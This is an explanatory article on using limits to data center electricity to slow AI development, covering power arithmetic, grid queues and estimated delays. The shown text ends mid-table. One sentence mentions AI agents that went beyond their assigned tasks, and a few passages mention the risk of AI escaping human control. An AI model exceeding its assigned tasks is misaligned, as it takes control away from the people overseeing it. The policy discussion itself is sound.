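# Limiting electricity to slow AI development: how it would work, and the case for and against

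## The proposal and the argument behind it

Limiting electricity is one of several proposals for slowing the development of artificial intelligence. A power limit is any deliberate restriction on the electricity available to AI data centers, whether a refusal, a cap, a delay or a cut-off. The most capable AI models come from data centers that draw as much electricity as cities, so supporters expect that a government able to restrict that electricity could slow the models' development.

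A data center is a building or campus that houses large numbers of computers and the equipment to power and cool them. The megawatt (MW) measures the rate at which a site draws electricity at a given moment, and a thousand megawatts make a gigawatt (GW). The megawatt-hour measures the amount of electricity used over time, so a site that draws 100 MW for a whole day uses 2,400 megawatt-hours. The builder of a large data center has to secure enough power for the site's highest draw, because the grid must be able to carry that draw at any moment. Builders usually do this through a grid connection, which is a utility's agreement and equipment to supply the site from the public network.

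The power that data centers draw has grown quickly. The largest data center of 2010, in downtown Chicago, could draw 0.1 GW, according to Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026). Some sites now in operation can draw 2 GW, enough for 1.6 million homes, and the chip designer Nvidia has announced plans for one a hundred times the size of the Chicago building. A typical AI data center uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, according to Daly's Associated Press article *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). At the same ratio of homes to gigawatts, that is about 125 MW. Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* reports that data centers of every kind used about 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, and that the United States accounted for 45% of the world's data center consumption in 2024.

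Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, use computing power, or compute, in three ways. They train models, run experiments to find better methods, and run finished models for users, which is called inference. Inference accounts for most of AI's electricity use, which grows by 30% a year in projections cited by Brookings. A crude limit on electricity would therefore affect people using chatbots as well as research. It would also affect services other than AI. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge put AI at about a quarter of data center workloads in 2025, with streaming, shopping and banking among the rest.

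### The forms a power limit can take

The bluntest form is a ban on new sites. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. Senate, would impose a nationwide moratorium, or legal pause, on building them. A grid operator can get a similar result by refusing to connect new sites, and Ireland's has restricted new data center connections around Dublin, as the World Economic Forum (2026) noted. A ban on new sites stops the growth of compute, but under either approach existing data centers keep running.

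A size cap bars only sites above some threshold. In April 2026 the Maine House of Representatives passed a bill to pause construction of large data centers until November 2027. *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, described the bill as one of about a dozen such efforts in the states. A cap appeals to states that want some of the business because it still allows small data centers. But a developer could spread 2 GW over a hundred sites of 20 MW each, so a cap holds back training only to the extent that a large model needs its hardware in one place.

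A national ceiling would close that gap by limiting the total electricity that all AI data centers in a country may draw. Someone would then have to divide that total among companies. If the government let them bid for shares, the richest frontier developers could outbid everyone else, and frontier training might keep growing even if the ceiling stayed the same.

Rationing by use comes closest to what people worried about frontier AI want, which is to allow electricity for uses such as a hospital's diagnostic software but not for training the next frontier model. It also requires the most from a regulator, because a meter measures how much electricity a site draws but not which of the three uses it went to.

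The last form, an emergency cut-off, acts on data centers that are already running. Ulrik Horn, who describes himself as an expert in the electric grid, suggested in *Ulrik Horn's Shortform* that governments could require a "kill switch" at data centers to protect the grid, and that AI safety would gain a physical lever as a by-product. Of the forms discussed, only a cut-off can remove compute within minutes, but it is a tool for a crisis and would do little to control the pace of development from year to year. Horn also liked the grid because its rules attract so little attention, but that advantage has largely gone. Daly counted anger over power prices among the key factors in Democratic wins in Georgia, Virginia and New Jersey in 2025.

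### Two groups that want the same measure

Most of that anger has little to do with the dangers of advanced AI. Semafor's *Data centers are wildly unpopular, poll shows* summarized a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed building data centers where they live. Half of the opponents cited the drain on resources such as water and energy, 22% cited quality of life, and one in five cited higher costs. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests* likewise attributed the protests to utility costs and noise rather than anti-AI sentiment. The Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) found that opinion on the environment and energy costs had worsened since January, though many people were still unsure or unfamiliar with data centers. The campaign group Demand Progress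 makes these complaints more angrily in MoveOn's *Fight back and ban construction of AI data centers*, asking Congress for a moratorium and blaming billionaires for "environmental catastrophe and skyrocketing utility costs".

A much smaller group wants frontier AI itself to slow down. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, set out the basic argument in a 2026 essay. He wrote that research on making AI safe takes time, and that if each generation of systems arrives before anyone knows how to make it safe, the result could be the death or disempowerment of everyone. He calls deliberate slowing "capability restraint". People who hold this view are interested in electricity because AI needs it, not because of household bills.

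The two groups can sign the same petition, but different things would satisfy them. A data center in a desert, with its own clean power plant and an owner who paid for every wire, would resolve most of the first group's complaints but do nothing for the second group, which wants AI development slowed. A chip that did twice the computing for the same electricity would also help the first group, but it would work against the second group's aim. In March 2026 Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and others offered something close to the desert arrangement, promising President Trump that they would build or buy new generation for their data centers and pay for grid upgrades, as Daly reported. If they keep the promise, electricity bills may be better protected without AI development slowing. Singapore lifted its own moratorium only after setting strict efficiency standards, according to the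 World Economic Forum. Such standards help a small country with a strained grid, but they also allow more compute per megawatt.

Some proposals deliberately combine the two motives. Kirsten Stade's article in Resilience promotes a "Limits to AI Act". It opens with AI agents that went beyond their assigned tasks and with the risk of human extinction, then turns to energy, water, air pollution and noise.

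### How electricity entered the argument

Calls to slow AI came before interest in its power supply. In December 2022, Grace (2022) complained in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people who feared extinction from AI had mostly dismissed the option of slowing it. Grace noted that societies often hold back valuable technologies, such as human cloning and nuclear energy, and listed about ten ways to do the same to AI. The list included reducing the available compute through rules on hardware production and trade, but not limiting electricity. The best-known appeal of the period, an open letter of March 2023, did not target electricity either. More than 1,000 scientists and business leaders asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If the companies refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium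 on training runs rather than on data centers.

*The AI Pentad, the CHARME2D Model* (Gao, Mittal and colleagues, March 2025) was an early academic statement of the electricity idea. It sorted the targets of AI regulation into humans and organizations, algorithms, data, computing and energy. Ben Buchanan's earlier "AI triad" had only algorithms, data and computing. Gao and colleagues argued that AI systems need more and more energy, noting that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had both named electricity as a coming or present shortage. Because governments already approve, restrict or modify energy projects, they concluded that energy supply is "a key lever for policymakers to influence AI development". They also compared existing rules and found that neither the European Union nor China regulated the energy use of AI.

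This is a fairly limited claim about where a government could intervene. Gao and colleagues did not estimate how much a given restriction would slow AI development, or examine how developers would respond. A government could also use electricity policy to speed up AI development, by approving power plants faster.

Senator Bernie Sanders took the idea into national politics. On 23 February 2026, after Denver's mayor announced a pause on data centers, Sanders's office agreed with local officials about land, water and electricity costs. It also argued for a moratorium because of the loss of tens of millions of jobs and the fear, among "very knowledgeable AI experts", that AI could become smarter than humans and escape their control. A month later Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the moratorium bill, which Daly judged unlikely to advance. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez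 Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Sanders's office said explicitly that the aim was to slow AI and "give democracy a chance to catch up". The pause would last until national safeguards ensured that AI is safe and effective, that workers share in the gains, and that data centers do not raise electricity prices or harm communities and the environment. To keep the work from moving abroad, the bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable safeguards.

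AI risk is more prominent in the March documents than in Sanders's February statement, which opened with the environment and ended with loss of control. Purser does not doubt that Sanders is sincere, but took this order as a sign that opposition to local construction is the main motive. The February statement does read that way, but the first safeguard demanded in the March documents concerns the safety of AI products. The opening findings of the U.S. Senate bill are mostly warnings from the AI industry itself, along with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity.

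### The chain of premises

Purser calls a data center moratorium "an attempted double-bank shot" because it aims to limit compute by regulating buildings, and to pause the growth of AI capabilities by limiting compute. The full argument for a power limit has five premises.

| Premise | What would break it |
|---|---|
| Frontier progress needs growing compute. | Better methods reach the same capability with less compute. |
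| Compute needs electricity. | Chips do much more computing per watt, or chips run short before electricity does. |
| Governments can withhold electricity. | No agency has the legal power to refuse it, or none is willing to. |
| Developers cannot easily get it another way or elsewhere. | They build their own power plants, or move to another state or country. |
| The time gained is worth the cost. | Nobody uses the time to make AI safer, or a more reckless rival takes the lead. |

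The first two premises describe the present fairly well. Carlsmith observes that frontier AI research, training and inference all rely on large amounts of compute, and that companies by default put that compute in large data centers that use a lot of power. He is much less sure about better methods, which do not depend on large, visible equipment in the same way. He counts them among his biggest uncertainties about any long pause.

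The first four premises are matters of degree, so the argument does not fail just because developers can evade part of the limit. Grace warned against treating a regulation as worthless because it fails to stop every dangerous project. Suppose that a limit denied developers half of the new electricity they wanted, and that they made up half of the shortfall with their own gas turbines and foreign sites. They would still get a quarter less new electricity than they had planned. Whether that reduction matters depends on how closely progress follows compute. But partial failures of several premises compound, and if any one of the four fails completely, the limit would not slow AI development even if the others hold. This could happen if a rival jurisdiction had unlimited power and the chips to use it.

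The premise about time differs from the others because a limit could slow AI and still do harm. Carlsmith offers a rough way to weigh the delay. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%, and he puts the risk of a civilization-ending catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year. If safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would end both kinds of risk, an assumption that favors speed, then each year of delay exposes a person alive today to a 0.75% chance of death and leaves civilization with a 0.1% chance of ruin. Delay is worth it as long as each extra year cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by more than a threshold somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks this is easy to achieve for the first few years, when safety researchers can solve the easier problems, and harder to sustain for decades. The philosopher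 Nick Bostrom, whose analysis he discusses, counts only the interests of people now alive and accepts a slowdown of a few years at most.

The calculation assumes an ideal pause that binds every developer everywhere and has no side effects, and a power limit in one country would fall far short of that. The time gained also has to be used for something. Purser asks what Congress plans to do with it, and would rather see money and legal authority for a public body that tests frontier models. A more sympathetic critic, in *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* (2026), expects a full year without new construction to delay frontier capabilities by a matter of months, but accepts that even this might leave the most important decisions to a more competent administration.

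## From electricity to computing power, and which input runs short

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of small calculations called floating-point operations (FLOP), each simple enough for a pocket calculator. The chips in a data center do these calculations, and each one uses a little electricity. Four quantities determine how many operations a site can complete:

operations = IT power × operations per second per watt × share of peak speed achieved × time

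IT power is the electrical capacity, in watts, serving the site's computing hardware. Operations per second per watt is the efficiency of that hardware at top speed. It depends on the chip and on numerical precision, which is how many bits, or binary digits, the chip uses for each number. A recent chip is rated for about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but the lower precision can make training less effective.

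The third term accounts for the fact that chips spend much of their time waiting for data. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, gives a range of 17% to 55% of peak speed for well-known models. Time is the length of the run in seconds.

A site needs a larger supply than its IT power, because cooling and electrical losses take a share. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses an overhead factor of about 1.2 at peak for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other owners. A data center with 100 MW of IT power therefore needs a supply of 120 to 140 MW. AI chips use about 40% of a site's power, and other server parts, networking and cooling use the rest, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

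A power limit applies to only one of the four terms, and a developer can change the others. Better cooling that cut the overhead factor from 1.4 to 1.2 would free about 17% more IT power under the same limit. Raising the share of peak speed from 30% to 45% would have the same effect as 50% more electricity. A developer could also use half the power and let the run take twice as long.

That last option has a practical limit. Training runs for notable models have lengthened by about 26% a year since 2010, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a study by EPRI (the US electricity industry's research institute) and Epoch AI. Many runs now last more than 100 days, and EPRI expects training times to grow by only 10 to 20% a year, because competition and fast-changing methods favor shorter runs.

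### How much electricity one training run needs

Epoch AI's article on decentralized training estimates how much computation a hypothetical cluster with 10 GW of site power could perform. The cluster is filled with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack that holds 72 chips and draws 132 kilowatts. Adding 10% for other IT equipment and multiplying by an overhead factor of 1.35 brings this to about 196 kilowatts per rack, so 10 GW can support about 51,000 racks. Each rack has a peak speed of 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations per second at 8-bit precision, for a total of about 2 × 10²² across the cluster. If the developer achieves 30% of that speed for 100 days, the cluster completes about 5 × 10²⁸ operations.

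Recent frontier models take far less computation to train, around 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). Epoch AI did not publish a power figure for a run of that size on GB200 racks, but it can be estimated by dividing Epoch's example by about 480. The run would need 107 racks, or about 7,700 chips, and would draw about 21 MW of site power for 100 days, of which 16 MW is IT power. A site that devoted a full gigawatt to the run would finish in about two days.

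Older chips need more electricity for the same computation. The table applies the same assumptions of 100 days and 30% of peak speed to four kinds of hardware. Its results are all calculated from published specifications and estimates, not measured in real runs.

| Chip | Numerical precision | Site power for 10²⁶ operations in 100 days | Time at a 1 GW site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 16-bit | about 110 MW | 11 days |
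| Nvidia H100 | 16-bit | about 58 MW | 6 days |
| Google TPU v5p | 8-bit | about 44 MW | 4 days |
| Nvidia H100 | 8-bit | about 29 MW | 3 days |
| Nvidia GB200 | 8-bit | about 21 MW | 2 days |

The A100 figure is scaled up from GPT-4, which OpenAI trained with about a fifth of 10²⁶ operations on a cluster drawing 22 MW. The H100 figures are based on EPRI's estimate that 100,000 of these chips need about 150 MW. Much of the apparent progress from the H100 to the GB200 comes from the switch to 8-bit numbers, and EPRI doubts that developers will get the full doubling from that switch. At 16-bit precision, the GB200 run would need about 42 MW.

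Even so, a 20 or 40 MW data center is small by current standards, and a size cap set above that level would still allow a training run of 10²⁶ operations at a single site. Frontier developers also use their chips for more than the final training run. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training, experiments and inference each took roughly a third of AI's power, whereas Brookings attributes the majority to inference.

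Chips also keep getting more efficient. According to EPRI, operations per watt rose by 40% a year across nine widely used AI chips and by 26% a year across a broader set of 47. Nvidia's B200, the chip inside the GB200, is 62% more efficient than the H100 of two years earlier, or 27% a year. If owners keep replacing their chips, a fixed supply of electricity supports twice as much computing after about two years at the faster rate and three at the slower rate. EPRI expects no physical limit to end this trend for at least another decade.

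EPRI's study calculates growth in the power of a training run by dividing growth in its operations by growth in its duration and by growth in hardware efficiency. When operations grow fourfold a year, duration by 26% and efficiency by 40%, power has to grow by a factor of 4 ÷ 1.26 ÷ 1.4, or about 2.3, each year.

By the same rule, if a freeze stopped the power behind the largest run from growing, longer runs and better chips could still multiply its operations by 1.26 × 1.4, or about 1.8, each year. With EPRI's slower forecast for length and its range of 33 to 52% for efficiency, the multiple is between 1.5 and 1.8. A freeze would therefore cut the growth of training compute from fourfold a year to less than twofold. To stop the growth, a government would have to reduce the power supply every year or keep new chips out as well. These figures are only a rough guide because, as EPRI warns,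 the factors affect one another. A developer short of power would probably push harder for longer runs and more efficient chips.

### How much power AI has now

In November 2026, the largest AI data center that Epoch AI tracks was the one Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 MW of IT power. Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), had about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, had about 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

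With overhead, New Carlisle needs roughly 1.2 GW, well below the 2 GW that Resilience's article gives for some sites now in operation. Sites of that size are under construction. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to reach 2.263 GW of IT power in 2028, and New Carlisle to reach 1.925 GW. These are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements, and about one in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4. They also measure what a site could draw at full capacity, which is often more than it actually uses.

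The record for power at a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, which is growth of about 2.3 times a year. The record for compute has doubled every seven months, or about 3.3 times a year. By Epoch AI's count, the largest site grew from the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips in September 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026. Together, the two growth rates imply that compute per unit of power rises 43% a year, close to the measured improvement in chips. Because compute per unit of power is rising, the site with the most power need not have the most compute. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data center by computing capacity, although New Carlisle has more power.

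Epoch AI estimated global AI capacity at about 30 GW at the end of 2025, roughly the peak demand of New York State. It multiplied the number of chips sold by each chip's rated power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and everything else. The result is the power supply needed if all those chips ran at full power at once. Actual consumption is lower, and the estimate cannot show how many chips had not yet been installed in a building with power.

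### Why the scarcest input matters

An AI data center needs chips, a building, electrical equipment, money and electricity, and the scarcest of these limits how fast new data centers can be built. If chip factories could supply only enough chips for 10 GW of new data centers a year, a government limit of 15 GW a year on new connections would not slow construction. But if chips were plentiful and connections were scarce, every megawatt the government withheld would leave chips idle or unsold.

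A strict enough limit can also create the scarcity of electricity it needs to work. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, forecasts that the United States will add 21 GW of data center capacity in 2026. If that forecast is right, a national limit of 25 GW on new capacity would have had no effect this year, while a limit of 10 GW would have left more than half of the new capacity without power unless the owners found another source.

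Raising the price of electricity would do little to slow AI development. A GB200 rack costs about $3 million, and running it for a year takes about 1,700 megawatt-hours, including overhead. At the average US household rate of 16 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs around $275,000, or 9% of the price of the rack, and large industrial users usually pay less than households. If a tax doubled the price of electricity, a frontier developer would lose some profit but would be very unlikely to leave such expensive hardware switched off. Ostrovsky similarly argues that because energy costs little relative to chips, operators who can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power too. A power limit therefore has to restrict the quantity of electricity or delay its supply.

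### Why the wait is for connections

The leaders of AI companies have complained for some time that they cannot get enough electricity. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that "every data center in the future will be power-limited". Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026), which quotes him, argues that the United States has the electricity but struggles to deliver it. Company leaders who want faster permits have a reason to stress the shortage, but the grid connection queues support much of what they say.

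Before a grid operator connects a new power plant or a large new customer, it has to check that the power lines can carry the extra electricity. Engineers first simulate the grid at peak demand with the new plant or customer connected, and estimate the cost of any upgrades. The applicant then decides whether to proceed, and almost 40% of the withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this point. In a second study, engineers work out the physical connection and its price. If the applicant still agrees, they sign a contract with the utility, which then starts building.

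Operators generally review applications in the order they arrive. Because an early place in the queue is cheap and valuable, developers apply before they have customers, or apply in several places for the same project. When a developer withdraws an application, engineers may have to redo the studies of projects behind it, since those studies assumed upgrades that nobody will now build. Applicants have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000.

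The resulting waits are long. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress. *Build AI in America*, a July 2025 policy paper from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave four to six years as typical for power plants. Large customers wait in a separate but similar queue, and good statistics on it are harder to find. Epoch AI gives more than 55 months for requests above 200 MW in its discussion of data centers, but this figure is so close to the median for power plants that it may come from their queue.

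Texas shows how far grid connection requests can exceed real projects. ERCOT, which operates the grid for most of the state, has never served more than 91.1 GW of demand, but in October 2025 it had requests to connect 143.5 GW of data centers. By June 2026, its queue of large customers had reached 438 GW, almost 90% of it data centers (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). The estimate was 474 GW by August, when the governor called for an audit of every data center in the queue (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*).

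*The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that Oncor, the utility for the Dallas area, alone held requests for 293 GW of data centers at the end of September. That is nearly ten times the power capacity of all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2025, so most of these data centers cannot be real. Oncor put forward 45 GW for Texas's new review process, and 10 GW of that was already drawing power. A government that refused half of the Texas queue might therefore block almost nothing that anyone was going to build. To slow AI, it would have to refuse projects that would otherwise be built.

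Power plants also face long waits to connect to the grid. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counts about 2,061 GW of generation and storage waiting across the United States, and developers have built only 13% of the capacity they applied to connect between 2000 and 2020, as Nexithon Technologies reported. Much of the existing fleet sits idle because companies built it for a few hours of extreme demand each year. The Rock Springs plant in Maryland has about 800 MW to spare and generates only 2% of what it could in a year. The obstacle is often the grid between such a plant and the customer. Where lines are congested, operators have to run expensive local plants while cheaper ones stand idle elsewhere, and such inefficiencies cost the country $11.5 billion in 2023.

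Generation runs short at peak hours, and data centers add to the peak because they run around the clock. PJM, the largest US grid operator, which serves an area between Chicago, New Jersey and North Carolina, could not buy enough future capacity in 2025 to cover its projected demand. ERCOT forecasts a shortfall in the summer of 2028. So America has plenty of electricity for most hours of the year but not on the hottest afternoons. Shortening the queue to connect to the grid doesn't guarantee that new plants get built. By August 2026 PJM had cleared more than 50 GW of solar, wind and batteries to connect, but Canary Media's *PJM has finally greenlit a lot of new clean power* asked whether they would be built.

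A government could limit data centers' electricity by refusing or delaying grid connections, which are already scarce. It could do this through the utilities and grid operators that already decide who connects and when. If it only blocked new power plants, data centers could use spare capacity at existing ones.

### Chips, money and building time

Grid connections are slow, but other inputs also take time to obtain. Epoch AI has estimated how long it takes to get more of each input as a developer's spending on compute rises, and the table lists those estimates alongside the grid figures.

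| Input | Typical time to get more of it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips from existing factories | about half a year | Epoch AI |
| Ordinary data center | 1 to 2 years | Epoch AI |
| Major upgrade of a chip factory | about 2 years | Epoch AI |
| Very large power plant | 2 to 3 years | Epoch AI |
| Transformers and circuit breakers from US makers | about 3 years | Anthropic |
| New advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years | Epoch AI |
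| Grid connection for a power plant | about 4.5 years | Works in Progress |
| New transmission line | more than 10 years | Anthropic |

Epoch AI (2025) found from satellite images, permits and company disclosures that a gigawatt data center can now be built in two years or less. xAI built the first Colossus data center in 122 days. A developer that starts building on the day it applies for a grid connection could easily finish before the connection is ready. This happened to xAI, which opened Colossus with an 8 MW grid supply and many gas turbines on site.

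The waits in the table overlap, so only the longest one sets the opening date. Suppose a site needs two years for construction, three for transformers and three and a half for its connection. A rule that delayed the connection by a year would also delay the opening by a year. If the connection needed only two years, the same rule would not delay the opening, because the transformers would take three years anyway.

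Shortages of transformers and workers do delay many projects. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, reports that shortages of skilled labor and equipment, along with local opposition, threaten even high-profile sites backed by big technology companies. Bryant (2026), in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, lists much the same problems and adds permit delays. Where these shortages are severe, some of the delay under a power limit would have happened anyway.

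Developers can get chips faster than grid connections as long as chip factories have spare capacity. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of Nvidia's chips, made one to two million H100s in 2024. By late 2025 customers had received a total of about 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. If demand outgrows the present factories, building new ones takes as long as getting a grid connection. Developers can use gas turbines when they lack a grid connection, but they have no similar way around a shortage of chip factories. Earlier work that EPRI cites found that chip production and power supply could both support fourfold annual growth in training compute until 2030, and that limits might start to slow growth soon afterwards.

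Money has not run short so far. Investment in AI computing infrastructure doubled to 1.4% of US economic output by the first quarter of 2026. In June Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or spend their reserves. In August Epoch AI concluded from a case study of Anthropic that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more frontier compute. If investors lost confidence, money could become the obstacle within months, and a limit on electricity would then add little further restriction.

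In the United States in late 2026, a grid connection is arguably the scarcest input for a large new site. The shortage has not yet stopped AI's growth, since the records for site power and site compute both kept rising through 2026. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues believe the grid cannot add capacity fast enough, but they call headlines about data center delays "often overblown" because they expect on-site generation to power well over half of new US data centers from 2028. A power limit that covered only the grid would therefore restrict an input that the largest developers already plan to do without.

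### How earlier forecasts have fared

Anthropic's 2025 paper forecast that the United States would need at least 50 GW of capacity for AI by 2028. The company was asking the government for faster permits, so it had reason not to understate the need, but the total looks attainable. If the country had about half of the world's 30 GW at the end of 2025, two annual doublings would take it from around 15 GW to 60 GW by the end of 2027. Ostrovsky considers 100 GW possible in the United States by the end of the decade. In August 2025, EPRI put US capacity at only 5 GW and described more than 50 GW by 2030 as plausible. The later figure of 15 GW is higher partly because the estimate behind it assumes that every chip sold runs at full power.

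Anthropic made a more ambitious forecast for individual sites, expecting a single training run to use a 2 GW data center in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. Colossus 2 may come close to the first figure. Epoch AI projects that it will have 1,531 MW of IT power in 2027, or about 2.1 GW with the usual overhead for its type of owner. The largest site under construction for 2028 is Fairwater in Wisconsin, which would need about 2.7 GW, just over half of Anthropic's forecast. EPRI's forecast of 1 to 2 GW for the largest runs in 2028 looks more accurate, unless developers combine several sites.

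Longer-range forecasts depend even more on where the hardware is located. In April 2025 researchers at Epoch AI projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 GW. They thought the industry could probably find the chips and the money, but that no existing industrial facility had that much power, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. A site the size that Fairwater is due to reach in mid-2028 would have to more than triple its power in two years to match that projection. That is slower than recent growth, but no developer has yet connected even 2 GW at one site.

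Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* judged that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be feasible by the end of the decade. On today's GB200 racks, such a run would need about 42 GW for 100 days, which is more than the world's total AI capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated that a run at that pace of growth would need a little over 5 GW. Better chips and longer runs would have to make up the difference, and developers don't need a utility's permission for either.

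## How far less computing power would slow AI progress

Better methods also let a developer make progress without more electricity, so the effect of a power limit depends on how much of AI's progress comes from compute. Developers can use compute to improve capability in two ways. They can use more of it in the final training run, by building a larger model or training it on more data. They can also use it for experiments, in which researchers try ideas on small models and scale up the ones that work. Successful experiments produce methods that get more capability from the same amount of compute.

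Researchers often multiply the number of training operations by the efficiency of the method to get a quantity called effective compute. A method that needs a third as many operations for the same result triples the effective compute of a given number of operations. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated this efficiency from more than 200 evaluations of language models between 2012 and 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, so methods became nearly three times as efficient each year. Growth in compute contributed even more to performance over that period.

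### Frontier models from modest training runs

The balance has since shifted towards algorithms. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave unusually detailed information about the company's training. He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outside estimates of training compute had usually been too high.

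Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore used less than five times as much compute as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The largest AI data center grew more than sevenfold in 20 months, so a large share of the new compute must have gone to something other than longer final training runs.

On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. The post noted that the figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward its successes. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the disclosure covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's largest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more compute. Nesov guessed that a model like Fable 5.0 would still need about 10²⁶ operations with the better methods of late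 2026.

Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the recent improvement. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 were about equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of general capability and o3 scored 149. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and the faster rise began roughly when developers turned to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* also notes that different kinds of training give different amounts of capability for the same compute.

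A limit aimed at single large runs would therefore miss many models. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 21 MW for 100 days on recent chips, and most of the 2026 Claude models used fewer operations than that, so a cap on sites above 100 MW would not have stopped them. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ operations can miss capable models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, so the company's disclosure of its training compute does not look like an attempt to escape regulation.

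Kaplan nevertheless calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because a developer spends far more on finding out how to train a model than on training it. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and only 9.6% of it on the final runs of released models. The shares at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax were 12.3% and 22.6%. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released.

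A run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $250 million, assuming mid-range values from Epoch AI of $2.25 an hour for a chip that reaches 25% of its peak speed. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing from July to September 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). One such run would take about 2.5% of that quarter's spending, so to slow Anthropic's progress, a government would have to restrict the company's total research compute.

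### A simple model of the delay

A short calculation using rough growth rates illustrates how much time a limit might gain. Suppose a leading developer's compute grows 3.3-fold a year, the same rate as the record for a single site, and its methods become either three or six times as efficient each year. The lower efficiency rate is close to the one Ho and colleagues found for 2012 to 2023. The higher one comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which puts the results of many tests on a single scale.

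Effective compute then grows about 10-fold a year (3.3 × 3) at the lower rate and about 20-fold (3.3 × 6) at the higher one. Logarithms turn these products into sums, which makes the contributions of compute and methods easy to compare. In base 10, compute adds 0.52 a year (the logarithm of 3.3), and methods add 0.48 (the logarithm of 3) or 0.78 (the logarithm of 6). A normal year of progress therefore adds 1.00 or 1.30 to the logarithm of effective compute.

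delay in years = progress lost during the limit ÷ progress in a normal year

If a government freezes compute for a year, the developer loses 0.52. At the lower rate, making up the loss takes 0.52 ÷ 1.00 of a normal year, or about 6 months. At the higher rate, it takes 0.52 ÷ 1.30, or about 5 months.

A freeze on electricity alone would slow progress less. If owners replace their chips with ones that are 40% more efficient, compute still grows 1.4-fold, which is worth 0.15. This reduces the loss to 0.37 and the delay to about 4.5 or 3.5 months. Replacing every chip within a year would be very expensive, so the real delay would probably be between the results for the two kinds of freeze.

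| What happens during a one-year limit | Delay if methods improve 3-fold a year | Delay if methods improve 6-fold a year |
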